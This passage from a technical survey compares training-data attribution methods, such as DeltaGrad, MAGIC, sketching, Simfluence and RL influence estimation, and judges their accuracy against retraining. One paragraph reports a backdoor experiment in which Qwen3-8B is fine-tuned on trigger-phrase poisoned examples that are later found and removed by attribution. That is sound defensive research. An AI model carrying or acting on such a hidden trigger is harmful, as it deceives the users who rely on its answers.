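Retraining without an example gives the exact counterfactual parameters $\theta'_t$, but it takes a full training run per removal. The first-order estimate takes much less computation and doesn't compute $\theta'_t$. Between these two, some methods reconstruct $\theta'_t$ approximately, some extrapolate more accurately from the recorded run, and one replaces the calculation with a model fitted to past runs. Predicting the size of the error can also be useful on its own.

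### Rebuilding the counterfactual path

DeltaGrad, the method of Wu and colleagues for updating a model after data is deleted, goes through the counterfactual run step by step but estimates most of its gradients. Suppose training uses full batches of $n$ examples, with average loss $F$, and a set $R$ of $r$ examples has to go. The retrained run is

$$\theta'_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\frac{\eta_t}{n-r}\Big[n\nabla F(\theta'_t)-\sum_{z\in R}\nabla\ell(z;\theta'_t)\Big]$$

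The sum over $R$ takes only $r$ gradients, so DeltaGrad computes it exactly at its current reconstruction of $\theta'_t$. The expensive part is $\nabla F(\theta'_t)$, which takes $n$ gradients. For most steps DeltaGrad estimates it as

$$\nabla F(\theta'_t)\approx\nabla F(\theta_t)+Q_t\,(\theta'_t-\theta_t)$$

where $\nabla F(\theta_t)$ comes from the log and $Q_t$ is a cheap substitute for the Hessian. The algorithm works as follows:

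1. During the original training, save the parameters and the average gradient at every step.
2. Start the new run from the same initial parameters and compute the full gradient exactly for a short burn-in period.
3. At each exact step, store two differences between the new run and the recorded one: the difference in parameters and the difference in gradients.
4. At other steps, use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to build $Q_t$ from the last few stored pairs, and estimate the full gradient with it.
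5. Return to an exact gradient every $T_0$ steps.

This removes the gradient substitution, apart from any error in the reconstructed parameters. It also reduces the curvature substitution, because the stored pairs compare the two runs directly. In the earlier example with loss $\theta^4/4$, the gradient is 1 at the recorded parameter of 1 and 0.125 at the counterfactual parameter of 0.5. Dividing the difference in gradients by the difference in parameters gives 1.75, which is exactly the average Hessian between the runs, while the Hessian at the recorded parameter is 3. The estimate becomes less accurate as the runs continue, until the next exact step refreshes it. The endpoint substitution is also unnecessary, since one can evaluate the test loss at the reconstructed parameters.

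For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that DeltaGrad's error shrinks faster than $r/n$, the order of the displacement itself. They also assume bounded gradients, a Hessian that changes gradually, and stored displacements that do not all point in nearly the same direction. Under similar conditions, by the bound worked out earlier, the first-order estimate for one removed example has an error of order $1/n^2$, which also shrinks faster than $1/n$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DeltaGrad is more accurate than the first-order estimate.

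With mini-batches of size $M$, their bound has an extra term, $1/M^{1/4}$, that does not depend on how many examples are removed. For their MNIST batches of 10,200, this term is about 0.1, compared with $r/n\approx0.00002$ for one removed image, so the bound is uninformative about single removals.

The measured errors are much better. Wu and colleagues deleted 100 examples one after another from regularised logistic regressions and compared the results with retraining:

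| Data | True displacement | DeltaGrad's error | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0050 | 0.00014 | 2.5× |
| Forest cover types | 0.0070 | 0.000020 | 2× |
| HIGGS (simulated physics data) | 0.000025 | 0.0000017 | 1.8× |
| RCV1 (news text) | 0.0119 | 0.0000035 | 6.5× |

The error was between 3% and 7% of the displacement in the two worst cases, and about 0.03% in the best. But the speed-ups are small, and smaller than the theory predicts, partly because the L-BFGS step runs inefficiently on graphics processors. At a speed-up of 2.5, scoring all 50,000 MNIST images in Hara and colleagues' experiment would take as long as training the model 20,000 times.

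The savings are much smaller for a neural network. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on MNIST, computed exact gradients for the first quarter of training and at least every second step after that, and used the approximation only where the loss seemed locally convex. Their method was 1.4 times as fast as retraining. They leave smaller batches and more complicated networks to future work.

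DeltaGrad is intended partly to protect privacy, for example when people ask for their data to be removed from a model. For this use, Wu and colleagues propose adding random noise to the parameters, scaled to a bound on the method's error, so that the updated model is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. The bound again relies on strong convexity. In *CHEF*, Wu, Weimer and Davidson (2021) adapted DeltaGrad to label cleaning by treating each corrected label as one deletion and one addition. Their method updated models up to 7.5 times as fast as retraining. They also assumed strong convexity, and they needed periodic exact steps because the errors of the gradient approximation are, in their words, "not negligible".

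### Computing the derivative exactly

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, makes no attempt to reconstruct $\theta'_t$. It computes the derivative of a test loss with respect to every example's weight, without the approximate Hessians, missing checkpoints and mismatched optimisers of cheaper estimators. The algorithm, called REPLAY, treats the parameters and the optimiser's running averages together as the state $s_t$:

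1. Start with a vector $u$, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
2. Recover the state and the batch for the last training step.
3. Differentiate the inner product of that step's result with $u$, holding $u$ fixed. The derivative with respect to the example weights is each example's contribution through that step. The derivative with respect to the incoming state becomes the new $u$.
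4. Repeat for each earlier step, and add up the contributions.

For plain SGD this is the same backward pass that Hara and colleagues use, but REPLAY needs much less storage. For $T$ updates, it stores only about $\log T$ states and recreates the others by rerunning short stretches of training, for a total of $T+T\log T$ training steps. In practice, processing one test example takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single processor for CIFAR-10. Processing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 2,500 hours.

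MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples as minus the sum of their derivatives, all evaluated at full weight. It therefore makes all three substitutions, even though it computes the derivative exactly. Its predictions extrapolate linearly from the recorded run, and they stay close to the results of actual retraining when 1% of the data is removed, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97.

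A simple case shows why this can work so well. Suppose the model estimates the mean of $n$ numbers by least squares, trained to the minimum. Removing a fraction $p$ of the numbers changes the mean by exactly $1/(1-p)$ times the amount the derivative predicts. Removing 1% of the data therefore makes the prediction 1% too small, and removing 20% makes it 20% too small. The error is small for small changes in the data weights because the outcome is smooth in those weights.

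In this case the rank correlation would be perfect even at 20%, because every group of the same size has the same correction factor. But Ilyas and Engstrom find that for real networks the rank correlation falls as they remove more data. A common factor could not cause this, so the error must differ between groups, as it would if some groups contained more redundant examples or changed the curvature more than others.

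They call their method "in some sense optimal among linear predictors". That description is fair for small removals, where no other straight line matches the outcome better. For larger removals, a line with a different slope could fit the actual outcomes better than the tangent. The smoothness condition described earlier also matters, because the derivative of an unsmooth run can be exact and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing data.

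### One replay for several test examples

MAGIC's main practical drawback is that each test example needs its own replay. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues used a sketch to estimate the results for many test examples from fewer replays. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix with one row per test example and one column per training example. Because REPLAY is linear in its starting vector, starting it from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the corresponding rows.

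The method measures a limited number of such combinations and estimates each row by its projection onto them. The projection also requires the inner product of every row with every measurement. For each replay, one forward pass through the training run computes these inner products for all the test examples at once.

Chen and colleagues choose the combinations in two ways. MAGE approximates the matrix as a whole, so it gives more weight to test examples with large derivatives. SPELL weights every test example equally, which suits the usual rank-correlation test. The table shows results for 500 test examples after removing a random 1% of the training data.

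| Model | SPELL, 50 replays | SPELL, 100 replays | MAGIC, 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, TinyStories | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods, including random combinations and replaying the first few test examples, but with a fifth of the replays it reached only about half the accuracy. MAGE with 100 replays reproduced the CIFAR-10 matrix with an error equal to 16% of the matrix's overall size, but its rank correlation was only 0.34. Most of the matrix's size evidently comes from a few test examples, so estimates for the others can be badly wrong without adding much to the total error.

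The sketch approximates MAGIC's derivatives but does not bring them any closer to the counterfactual run. If it used one replay for every test example, it would at best match MAGIC.

### Adding the next term

A better extrapolation also takes into account how the derivative changes as the example loses weight. Let $D_t$ be the first derivative at full weight, as before, and $S_t$ the second. Differentiating the recursion for $D_t$ once more gives

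$$S_{t+1}=Z_tS_t-\eta_t\,C_t[D_t,D_t]+2a_t\frac{\eta_t}{M}H_*(\theta_t)D_t$$

where $C_t[D_t,D_t]$ is the vector obtained by applying the third derivatives of the batch loss to $D_t$ twice. The second-order estimate of the displacement is $D_T+\tfrac12S_T$. The term with $C_t$ corrects the curvature substitution, and the term with $H_*$ corrects the gradient substitution. The accumulative estimate includes the correction with $H_*$ but leaves the curvature uncorrected.

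In the four-number case, the true displacement is −1. The second-order estimate settles at −0.9375, compared with −0.75 for the first-order estimate, and a third-order term would bring it to −0.984. The true displacement is also −1 in the two eight-example cases that combined both errors. In those cases, the accumulative estimate is −1.50 and −0.75, and the second-order estimate is −0.72 and −0.86, which is the closest of the three estimates each time.

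For quadratic losses the extra term has a simple form. *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in Linear System Identification and LQR Control* (2025) derives it for models that learn the dynamics of a physical system from recorded trajectories. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the total loss, and $H_k$ and $g_k$ the Hessian and gradient of trajectory $k$'s share. Then removing that trajectory changes the parameters by

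$$H^{-1}g_k+H^{-1}H_kH^{-1}g_k+\text{remainder}$$

The remainder is at most $\delta^2/(1-\delta)$ times the first term, where $\delta$ measures how much of the total curvature comes from trajectory $k$. This bound holds for distances weighted by $H$, but not necessarily for ordinary distances. With $N$ equally informative trajectories, $\delta$ is about $1/N$. The four-number case has $\delta=1/4$, and its remainder of 0.0625 equals the bound.

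The second-order term is computationally demanding for a neural network. It depends on the square of $D_t$, so, like the accumulative estimate, it needs a separate vector for every training example.

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* uses "second-order" in a different sense, for an estimator called Diff-In that sums products of Hessians and gradients at a few saved checkpoints. These products come from expanding the training run in powers of the learning rate, whereas the correction above expands in the example's weight. Even a complete expansion of Diff-In's kind would only approximate the first-order estimate. The published formula also omits the removed example's direct effect on the parameters, so in the four-number case it predicts that removing the 4 raises the parameter, when removing it actually lowers the parameter. Diff-In still beat earlier methods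 by 6% to 10% at finding mislabelled data, another sign that such tests are a poor measure of counterfactual accuracy.

### Sketching many terms at once

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) uses random directions to avoid a separate calculation for every example. The method lowers each example's weight by $z$ times a random complex number, where $z$ is a symbol with no numerical value. Running the training algorithm on these weights produces parameters that are polynomials in $z$. The coefficient of $z$ contains the first derivative in the random direction, the coefficient of $z^2$ contains the second, and so on up to a chosen order.

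Repeating this for $k$ random directions gives $k$ sets of polynomials to store. To predict any quantity after any small deletion, one evaluates that quantity on the polynomials and weights the coefficients by how strongly each random direction overlaps with the deleted set. On average, the weighted coefficients give the right Taylor series. Unlike MAGIC, the method doesn't require the test example before the compute-intensive step starts.

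Gunn proves that the prediction error can be made arbitrarily small if the algorithm is *stable*, which in the basic version means that the Taylor coefficients shrink faster than exponentially as their order rises. For an error of $\varepsilon$, training time and storage grow by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. An error of 0.01 would take on the order of 10,000 times the training time and storage of one ordinary model.

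The assumption excludes the two-valley example, where the Taylor series diverges once the runs have moved far enough apart. It is also of little use for networks with kinks, since a polynomial fitted on one side of a kink doesn't describe the other side. Gunn reports that the assumption held in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model. It is not known whether it holds for large networks.

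Single examples are also hard to estimate because each random direction mixes the effects of all $n$ of them. According to Gunn's variance formula, with $k$ directions the first-order part of the estimate for one example has a typical error of about $\|v\|/\sqrt k$, where $v$ is the list of all $n$ influences. An average entry of $v$ has size $\|v\|/\sqrt n$. Distinguishing an ordinary example from noise therefore takes about $n$ directions, and at least as much computation as retraining without each example. The sketch is better suited to examples or groups with unusually large effects, such as the works of one artist that a model has imitated closely. This is close to Gunn's motivating case.

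### Fitting a simulator

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, take a different approach and learn to predict training runs from other training runs. They record how the loss on a test example changes during runs that use the training examples in different orders. A simple simulator then predicts the loss after each update as

$$\ell_{t+1}=\alpha_t\,\ell_t+\beta_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are sums of fitted coefficients, one pair for each training example in the batch. To ask about a run that never took place, one gives the simulator a different sequence of batches.

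This method uses no gradients, Hessians or saved parameters, so it does not expand around a recorded run or make any of the three substitutions. Its error comes instead from the simulator's form and from fitting it to a limited number of runs. The factor $\alpha_t$ lets an example's effect depend on what the model learned earlier.

A simulator of this form can be wrong because the current loss does not determine the next loss. In the toy case with test example 2, parameter values of 1 and 3 both give a loss of 0.5. One update on example 4 alone, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers the loss to 0.125 if the parameter is 1 and raises it to 1.125 if the parameter is 3. Any function of the current loss and the batch must give the same prediction for both. The coefficients also describe an example's usual effect across the observed runs, which may differ from its effect in the run of interest.

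### Predicting the size of the error

Deng and colleagues keep the first-order estimate and use a proxy for its error to judge how far to trust it for each example. The proxy adds up the errors expected at each AdamW update. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the size of the new error is roughly $\eta_t$ times the sum of two terms. The first, $\|\hat\Delta_t\|^2/\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}$, comes from changing curvature and would also arise under SGD. Here $\hat\Delta_t$ is the estimated displacement and $\hat v_t$ is AdamW's running average of the squared gradient. The second, $(H_t\hat\Delta_t)_i^2/\hat v_{t,i}$, comes from AdamW's use of squared gradients. Evaluating both terms along the recorded run takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

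The test of the proxy used two small MNIST networks at two learning rates, with a retraining for each of the 4,992 training images. The proxy's high rank correlation with the true error (0.83 to 0.89) may partly reflect when each image appeared, since an earlier removal leaves more steps over which both the proxy and the true error can grow. It would be useful to know how well the proxy ranks images within a single batch.

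The proxy cannot correct the estimate, because it gives the size of the error but not its direction. It also drops the third derivatives of the loss, so its values are only relative, and it ignores how later updates shrink or amplify earlier errors. Its best use is probably to choose which examples to test by retraining.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

Deng and colleagues limit the error in choosing training data by extrapolating over only a short stretch of training. At each step, they draw a batch of candidates, estimate how each would change the parameters $K$ updates later, and score it by the inner product of that change with the current validation gradient. They train on the best candidates and repeat the process from the resulting parameters. Each estimate therefore covers at most $K$ later updates, and the run already includes the changes caused by earlier selections.

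In the MNIST test described earlier, the best $K$ rose from 5 to 10 to 25 as the learning rate fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. Since 25 was the longest look-ahead tested, the true optimum at the lowest rate could be longer. The trend fits the error analysis, but the summed learning rate over the look-ahead is not the only factor, because the learning rate fell by a factor of 100 while the best $K$ rose only fivefold.

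They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on the Tulu3 instruction set, looking ahead two steps and keeping half the candidates. This gave a test perplexity of 1.89, where lower values mean better predictions. Scoring the data over a complete reference run and then retraining on the selected half gave 1.96, and a short look-ahead with the SGD formula gave 2.03. The shorter horizon may not be the only reason the look-ahead method did better than the reference-run method. Dropping half the data moves the new run far from the reference run, while the look-ahead method always scores candidates for the model it is training.

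### Cost against accuracy

The table compares the methods for a run of $T$ updates. "Next order" means the method corrects the leading part of an error but leaves a smaller remainder.

| Method | Gradient substitution | Curvature substitution | Endpoint substitution | Computation | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | remains | remains | remains | about one training per test loss | parameters at every step |
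| Accumulative estimate | next order | remains | remains | about one training per removed example | parameters at every step, one vector per example |
| DeltaGrad | almost removed | reduced | removed | 15–70% of a retraining per removal | parameters and gradients at every step |
| MAGIC | remains | remains | remains | 3–5 trainings per test example | about $\log T$ states |
| SPELL and MAGE | remains | remains | remains | one replay and one forward pass per measurement | estimated scores for every pair of examples |
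| Gunn's sketch | next order or higher | next order or higher | next order or higher | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trainings in total | about $1/\varepsilon^2$ models |
| Simfluence | does not arise | does not arise | does not arise | several training runs to fit | loss curves |

The choice of method depends mostly on whether there are more removals or more test examples to study. DeltaGrad's computation grows with the number of removals, but each reconstructed model can be evaluated on any number of test examples. Its 1.4-fold speed-up offers little benefit for studying ten suspicious training examples in a neural network, since exact retraining takes only ten runs and leaves no approximation error. MAGIC's computation grows with the number of test examples instead, and each replay covers every training example. It therefore takes far less computation when there is one puzzling prediction with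 50,000 possible causes, and a few retrainings can then check the examples it ranks highest.

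## Which missing run the estimate should be judged against

An estimate's error depends on what it is meant to estimate. The first-order estimate is exact for the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. For the effect of removing the example entirely, it could be judged against any of several counterfactual runs.

### One run or many

The strictest target is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which keeps the recorded run's initial parameters, batches and learning rates. Its defenders want to explain the model that was actually trained, so if a deployed model makes a mistake, they consider the models that other seeds would have produced irrelevant. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) describes work on this target, from Hara and colleagues to Wang and colleagues, as attributing influence to one use of an example at one moment in training.

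The objection is that another seed may give a different answer. In the two-valley case, suppose the parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 after the first update, depending on the seed, and that removing the example shifts it by −0.1. The 5% of runs that would have been between 0 and 0.1 at that point then end near −1 instead of 1, and nearly all the others end where they did before. The average effect is −0.1, but hardly any single run shows an effect of that size. The average would be more useful to someone choosing data for the next model, whose seed is still unknown.

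*Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the full distribution of outcomes with and without the example. The difference can be measured as a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance needed to move the outcomes of one distribution to match the other. The choice of measure can change which example ranks as most influential. In a small regression task, one training point had the largest effect on the mean prediction, but removing a different point changed the distribution more because it made the predictions much more uncertain.

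The method samples the missing distribution without retraining:

1. Train the model with several seeds.
2. Alongside each run, compute the derivative of its parameters with respect to the example's weight, and use it to shift that run's outcome.
3. Compare the original outcomes with the shifted ones.

The derivative follows the same recursion as the first-order estimate. Computing it forwards during training requires no saved checkpoints, but it does require a separate vector for each example or group to be removed. In a test on a concrete-strength dataset, shifting the outcomes brought them closer to those of real retraining, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

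Averaging over seeds does not remove the error from the missing runs, since every shifted outcome relies on a first-order estimate. In the four-number case, all seeds lead to the same minimum, so the estimated change in the mean is 25% too small however many seeds one uses. In the two-valley case at time 5, the estimates average exactly −0.1, which is correct, but the 1% of runs closest to the ridge contribute 83% of that average, so the method needs enough seeds to get the mean right. Even then, the shifted outcomes are far too spread out, with a variance of about 1.85 when the true variance after removal is about 0.98.

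*Distributional Training Data Attribution* calls leave-one-out retraining "just noisy", because differences between seeds hide the effect of one example. This explains well why estimates match poorly in tests that retrain with new seeds, but not why Deng and colleagues found low correlations, because their retraining kept the recorded run's randomness fixed.

For long runs, the same work suggests replacing the derivative with the classical influence function, which needs less computation. It proves that the derivative converges to the influence function, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat, if the learning rate falls suitably, training reaches a local minimum, and some further conditions hold. In the concrete test, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 0.9. Because both are derivatives, their agreement doesn't show how well either one extrapolates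 to full removal.

### Extra training as a nuisance

Bae and colleagues object to retraining as a standard for a different reason. If training stopped early, continuing from the resulting model without an example also trains the model further. Suppose training in the four-number case stops after one update, at 0.5. Continuing without the 4 takes the parameter to 0, a change of −0.5, while continuing with all four numbers would take it to 1. Removing the 4 therefore lowers the result by 1, but the observed change is only −0.5 because the extra training adds 0.5. Bae and colleagues call the extra training "simply a nuisance" and conclude that, to the extent that it causes the mismatch between influence functions and retraining, influence functions are arguably more useful.

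They split the mismatch into five parts, and count only the last two as errors:

- The *warm-start gap* arises because training from scratch and training from the finished model can reach different minima.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished model.
- The *non-convergence gap* comes from the extra training.
- The *linearization error* comes from replacing the response to removal with a straight line.
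- The *solver error* comes from multiplying by the inverse Hessian only approximately.

Their alternative target, the *proximal Bregman response function*, leaves out the first three. It starts at the final parameters $\theta_T$ and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta_T)-\frac1n\,\ell(z^*;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_T\|^2$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the damping. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term is equivalent to training on the finished model's predictions as labels. The finished model already fits these labels perfectly, so the parameters move only because of the second term, which favors a higher loss on the removed example.

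The targets were compared by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. For a fully connected network, the influence function's rank correlation was 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the finished model, and 0.99 with the new target. For ResNet-20, the correlations were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76, in the same order. Correlations from 20 removals are imprecise, but these differences are too large to be due to chance.

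This argument does not apply to the error from missing counterfactual parameters. In the trajectory-specific comparison, both runs start from the same parameters and stop after the same number of updates, so neither gets extra training. The gradient and curvature substitutions are part of the linearization error, which Bae and colleagues themselves count as an error.

The four-number case shows both kinds of mismatch. After one update, the true displacement is −0.5, and the first-order estimate is exact. The influence function at the same point gives −0.875, mostly because it estimates a different quantity. Without damping, the true value of that quantity is −1.167, so the influence function's estimate is also 25% too small in magnitude, because the Hessian still includes the removed example.

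For most of the networks tested, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. This is reassuring for small moves around a finished model, and the new target keeps moves small by penalising changes in the predictions and parameters. But it is weak evidence that an estimate can follow two runs as they separate over thousands of updates.

### Exact answers that disagree

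*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point. It defines an influence question by three parts: the behaviour to explain, the change made to the training example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. A difference between an estimate and a reference counts as approximation error only if the two agree on all three.

They tested this on FashionMNIST with a regularised logistic regression. Training it almost exactly to its minimum let them compute the answers to different questions accurately and compare the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples. They repeated this with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's tau. The *logit* is the model's raw score for a class, and the *margin* is that score minus the highest score of any other class.

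| Part that changes | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | test loss and margin | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | test loss and logit | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change to the example | removal and extra weight of $10^{-3}$ | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Change to the example | removal and extra weight of $10^{-1}$ | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | one update and five updates | 0.96 | 0.97 |
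| Training process | one update and the influence function | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row matters most in practice. An influence function and a method that compares gradients, such as TracIn, can produce unrelated rankings even if each estimates its own target accurately, so their disagreement is not evidence that either has a large error.

For logistic regression, removal and a very small extra weight of $10^{-5}$ gave almost the same ranking, with a tau of 0.98. This is close to a direct comparison of the derivative with full removal. In a convex problem with 20,000 training examples, extrapolation error evidently has little effect on the ranking.

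Unfinished training, the nuisance that Bae and colleagues describe, is another likely explanation for the near-zero values for removal in the convolutional network. It may account for them better than the difference between removal and extra weight does. Removing an example should have the opposite effect to adding weight, so the comparison reverses one of the signs. With extra weight of $10^{-3}$, the signs then agreed for only 5% of the examples. This would happen if both retrainings mostly continued the network's unfinished training and so moved the test loss in the same direction.

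The choice of which behaviour to explain can also determine whether attribution is useful. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. TracIn found the poisoned examples much better when applied to the logit of the wrong answer than when applied to the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of its logit-based ranking and retraining cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, the same rate as after removing the poisoned examples directly. This test removes 500 examples at once, so it doesn't measure how accurate any single score is.

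### When the model produces its own data

All these targets assume that the rest of the training data stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the counterfactual run would have collected different data, so an estimate that uses the recorded batches makes another substitution, in addition to those for the gradient, curvature and endpoint.

Rege distinguishes *replay*, which trains the changed model on the recorded data, from *recollection*, which lets it gather its own. The recollection target fixes everything up to and including the chosen sample, gives that sample less weight or none in training, and averages over the data that might follow. For a small change in weight, the product rule splits the effect in two:

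$$\sum_c Q(c)\,\dot F(c)+\sum_c\dot Q(c)\,F(c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $Q(c)$ is its probability, $F(c)$ is the final model's score after training on it, and dots denote derivatives with respect to the sample's weight. The first sum is the average replay effect. The second accounts for how the weight changes the data the model collects, and it is zero for a fixed dataset.

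Replay cannot recover the second sum in general, which Rege proves with a two-round example. The first sample sets a parameter $\theta$ to 0, and without that sample $\theta$ would be −1. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, and this result is the final score. In the recorded run, both results are equally likely whatever the value of $\gamma$. Replay keeps the recorded result, so it shows no effect from removing the first sample. But removal actually changes the expected score from 0.5 to 0.12 if $\gamma=2$ and to 0.88 if $\gamma=-2$. Even a set of replays covering every possible sequence of later data would be the same for both values of $\gamma$.

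The effect can be recovered when the model influences later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. Each recorded future then gets the weight

$$\prod_s\frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and replay supplies $\theta'_s$. The unknown probabilities of situations and rewards cancel. The recorded model must have had some chance of taking every action that the changed model might take, and one must know the update rule and how to compute the final score.

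This result concerns what can be determined from the probability distribution of recorded futures. A single log contains only one future after the removed sample, so it is not enough to determine the average. Over a long run, the product of ratios can also vary enormously, which would make the average hard to estimate from a limited number of logs.

Replay can even get the direction of an update's effect wrong. Rege proves this for a learner that chooses between two slot-machine arms. In one instance of the construction, arm 1 always pays and arm 0 pays 95% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing arm 1, chooses it and wins, which raises the chance to 50%. A much larger update follows the second choice. On average, replay predicts that removing the first update would raise the final chance of choosing arm 1 by 0.012, but the chance falls by 0.223 when the later data are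 collected again. The update rule rewards an unlikely choice more strongly, so if the recorded data make the learner choose arm 1 again, it ends with a slightly higher chance without the first update. When the learner makes the second choice itself, it chooses arm 1 only half as often as it would have with the first update, and that choice largely decides the outcome.

The paper's main text instead attributes the reversal to the learner getting no reward and therefore turning to the better arm. That cannot happen here, because the update rule changes nothing after a zero reward. The proof uses a reward of 1 and does not depend on this explanation.

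The reversal also requires a large step. For this kind of learner, Rege shows that the gap between replay and recollection is of order $\eta^2$ when the learning rate $\eta$ is small and neither action is close to certain. The influence is usually of order $\eta$, so replay is then a good approximation.

### Separating optimization from sampling

*RL-IF* estimates both sums for PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO works in rounds, collecting a buffer of data with the current model and then making several updates on it. In a later round, the derivative of the parameters follows

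$$D_{t+1}=Z_tD_t+W_tD_{\text{start}},\qquad W_t=-\frac{\eta_t}{M}\sum_{x\in B_t}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_t)\,\nabla\log P(x\mid\theta_{\text{start}})^\top$$

where "start" refers to the beginning of the round and $P(x\mid\theta_{\text{start}})$ is the probability of collecting $x$. The first term is the *optimization part*, the same propagation as for a fixed dataset. The second is the *sampling part*. If the changed model would be more likely to collect $x$, the gradient of $x$ counts for more. There is no sampling part in the removed sample's own round, because the model had already collected that buffer. One backward pass can still score every sample.

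In practice, the method replaces the probability of collecting $x$ with the probability of the action in $x$. This ignores how earlier actions change which situations the model encounters.

*RL-IF* also gives a theorem suggesting that the sampling part is small. The bound on its accumulated size relative to the optimization part grows only slowly with the number of rounds. But the theorem assumes a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removed sample appeared, and no single schedule can satisfy this for samples from different rounds. With a constant learning rate, the same argument gives a bound that grows exponentially.

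The experiments compare predictions with the results of retraining in which the model collects new data. Those on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, remove random subsets of 4,096 samples, retrain 32 times for each subset, and measure rank correlation. Those on FrozenLake, a small navigation game, remove single samples and measure ordinary correlation.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
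|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Optimization part only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Both parts | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Including the sampling part made no difference for the robots, but neither version was accurate, with correlations of about 0.2, so this is weak evidence that sampling effects are small. Including it seemed to help in FrozenLake, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the optimization-only result had a standard error of 0.16.

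*RL-IF* links the difference to the learning rate times the sensitivity of the model's choices, divided by the curvature of the loss. This ratio is about 18,000 times larger for FrozenLake than for Ant, but only about ten times larger without the division by curvature. That division nearly cancels out of the paper's bound when the learning rate is small.

The same work uses the optimization part to filter training data. The procedure trains for up to five rounds, removes the samples with the most harmful scores, and retrains from the start of that stretch on the remaining data. Across six tasks, it matched the performance of standard PPO with an average of 43% fewer rounds of data collection. On Ant, the best average reward rose from 734 to 1,643. The second training pass reuses the recorded data instead of collecting more, so within each stretch the filter needs only the replay effect, not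 the sampling part.
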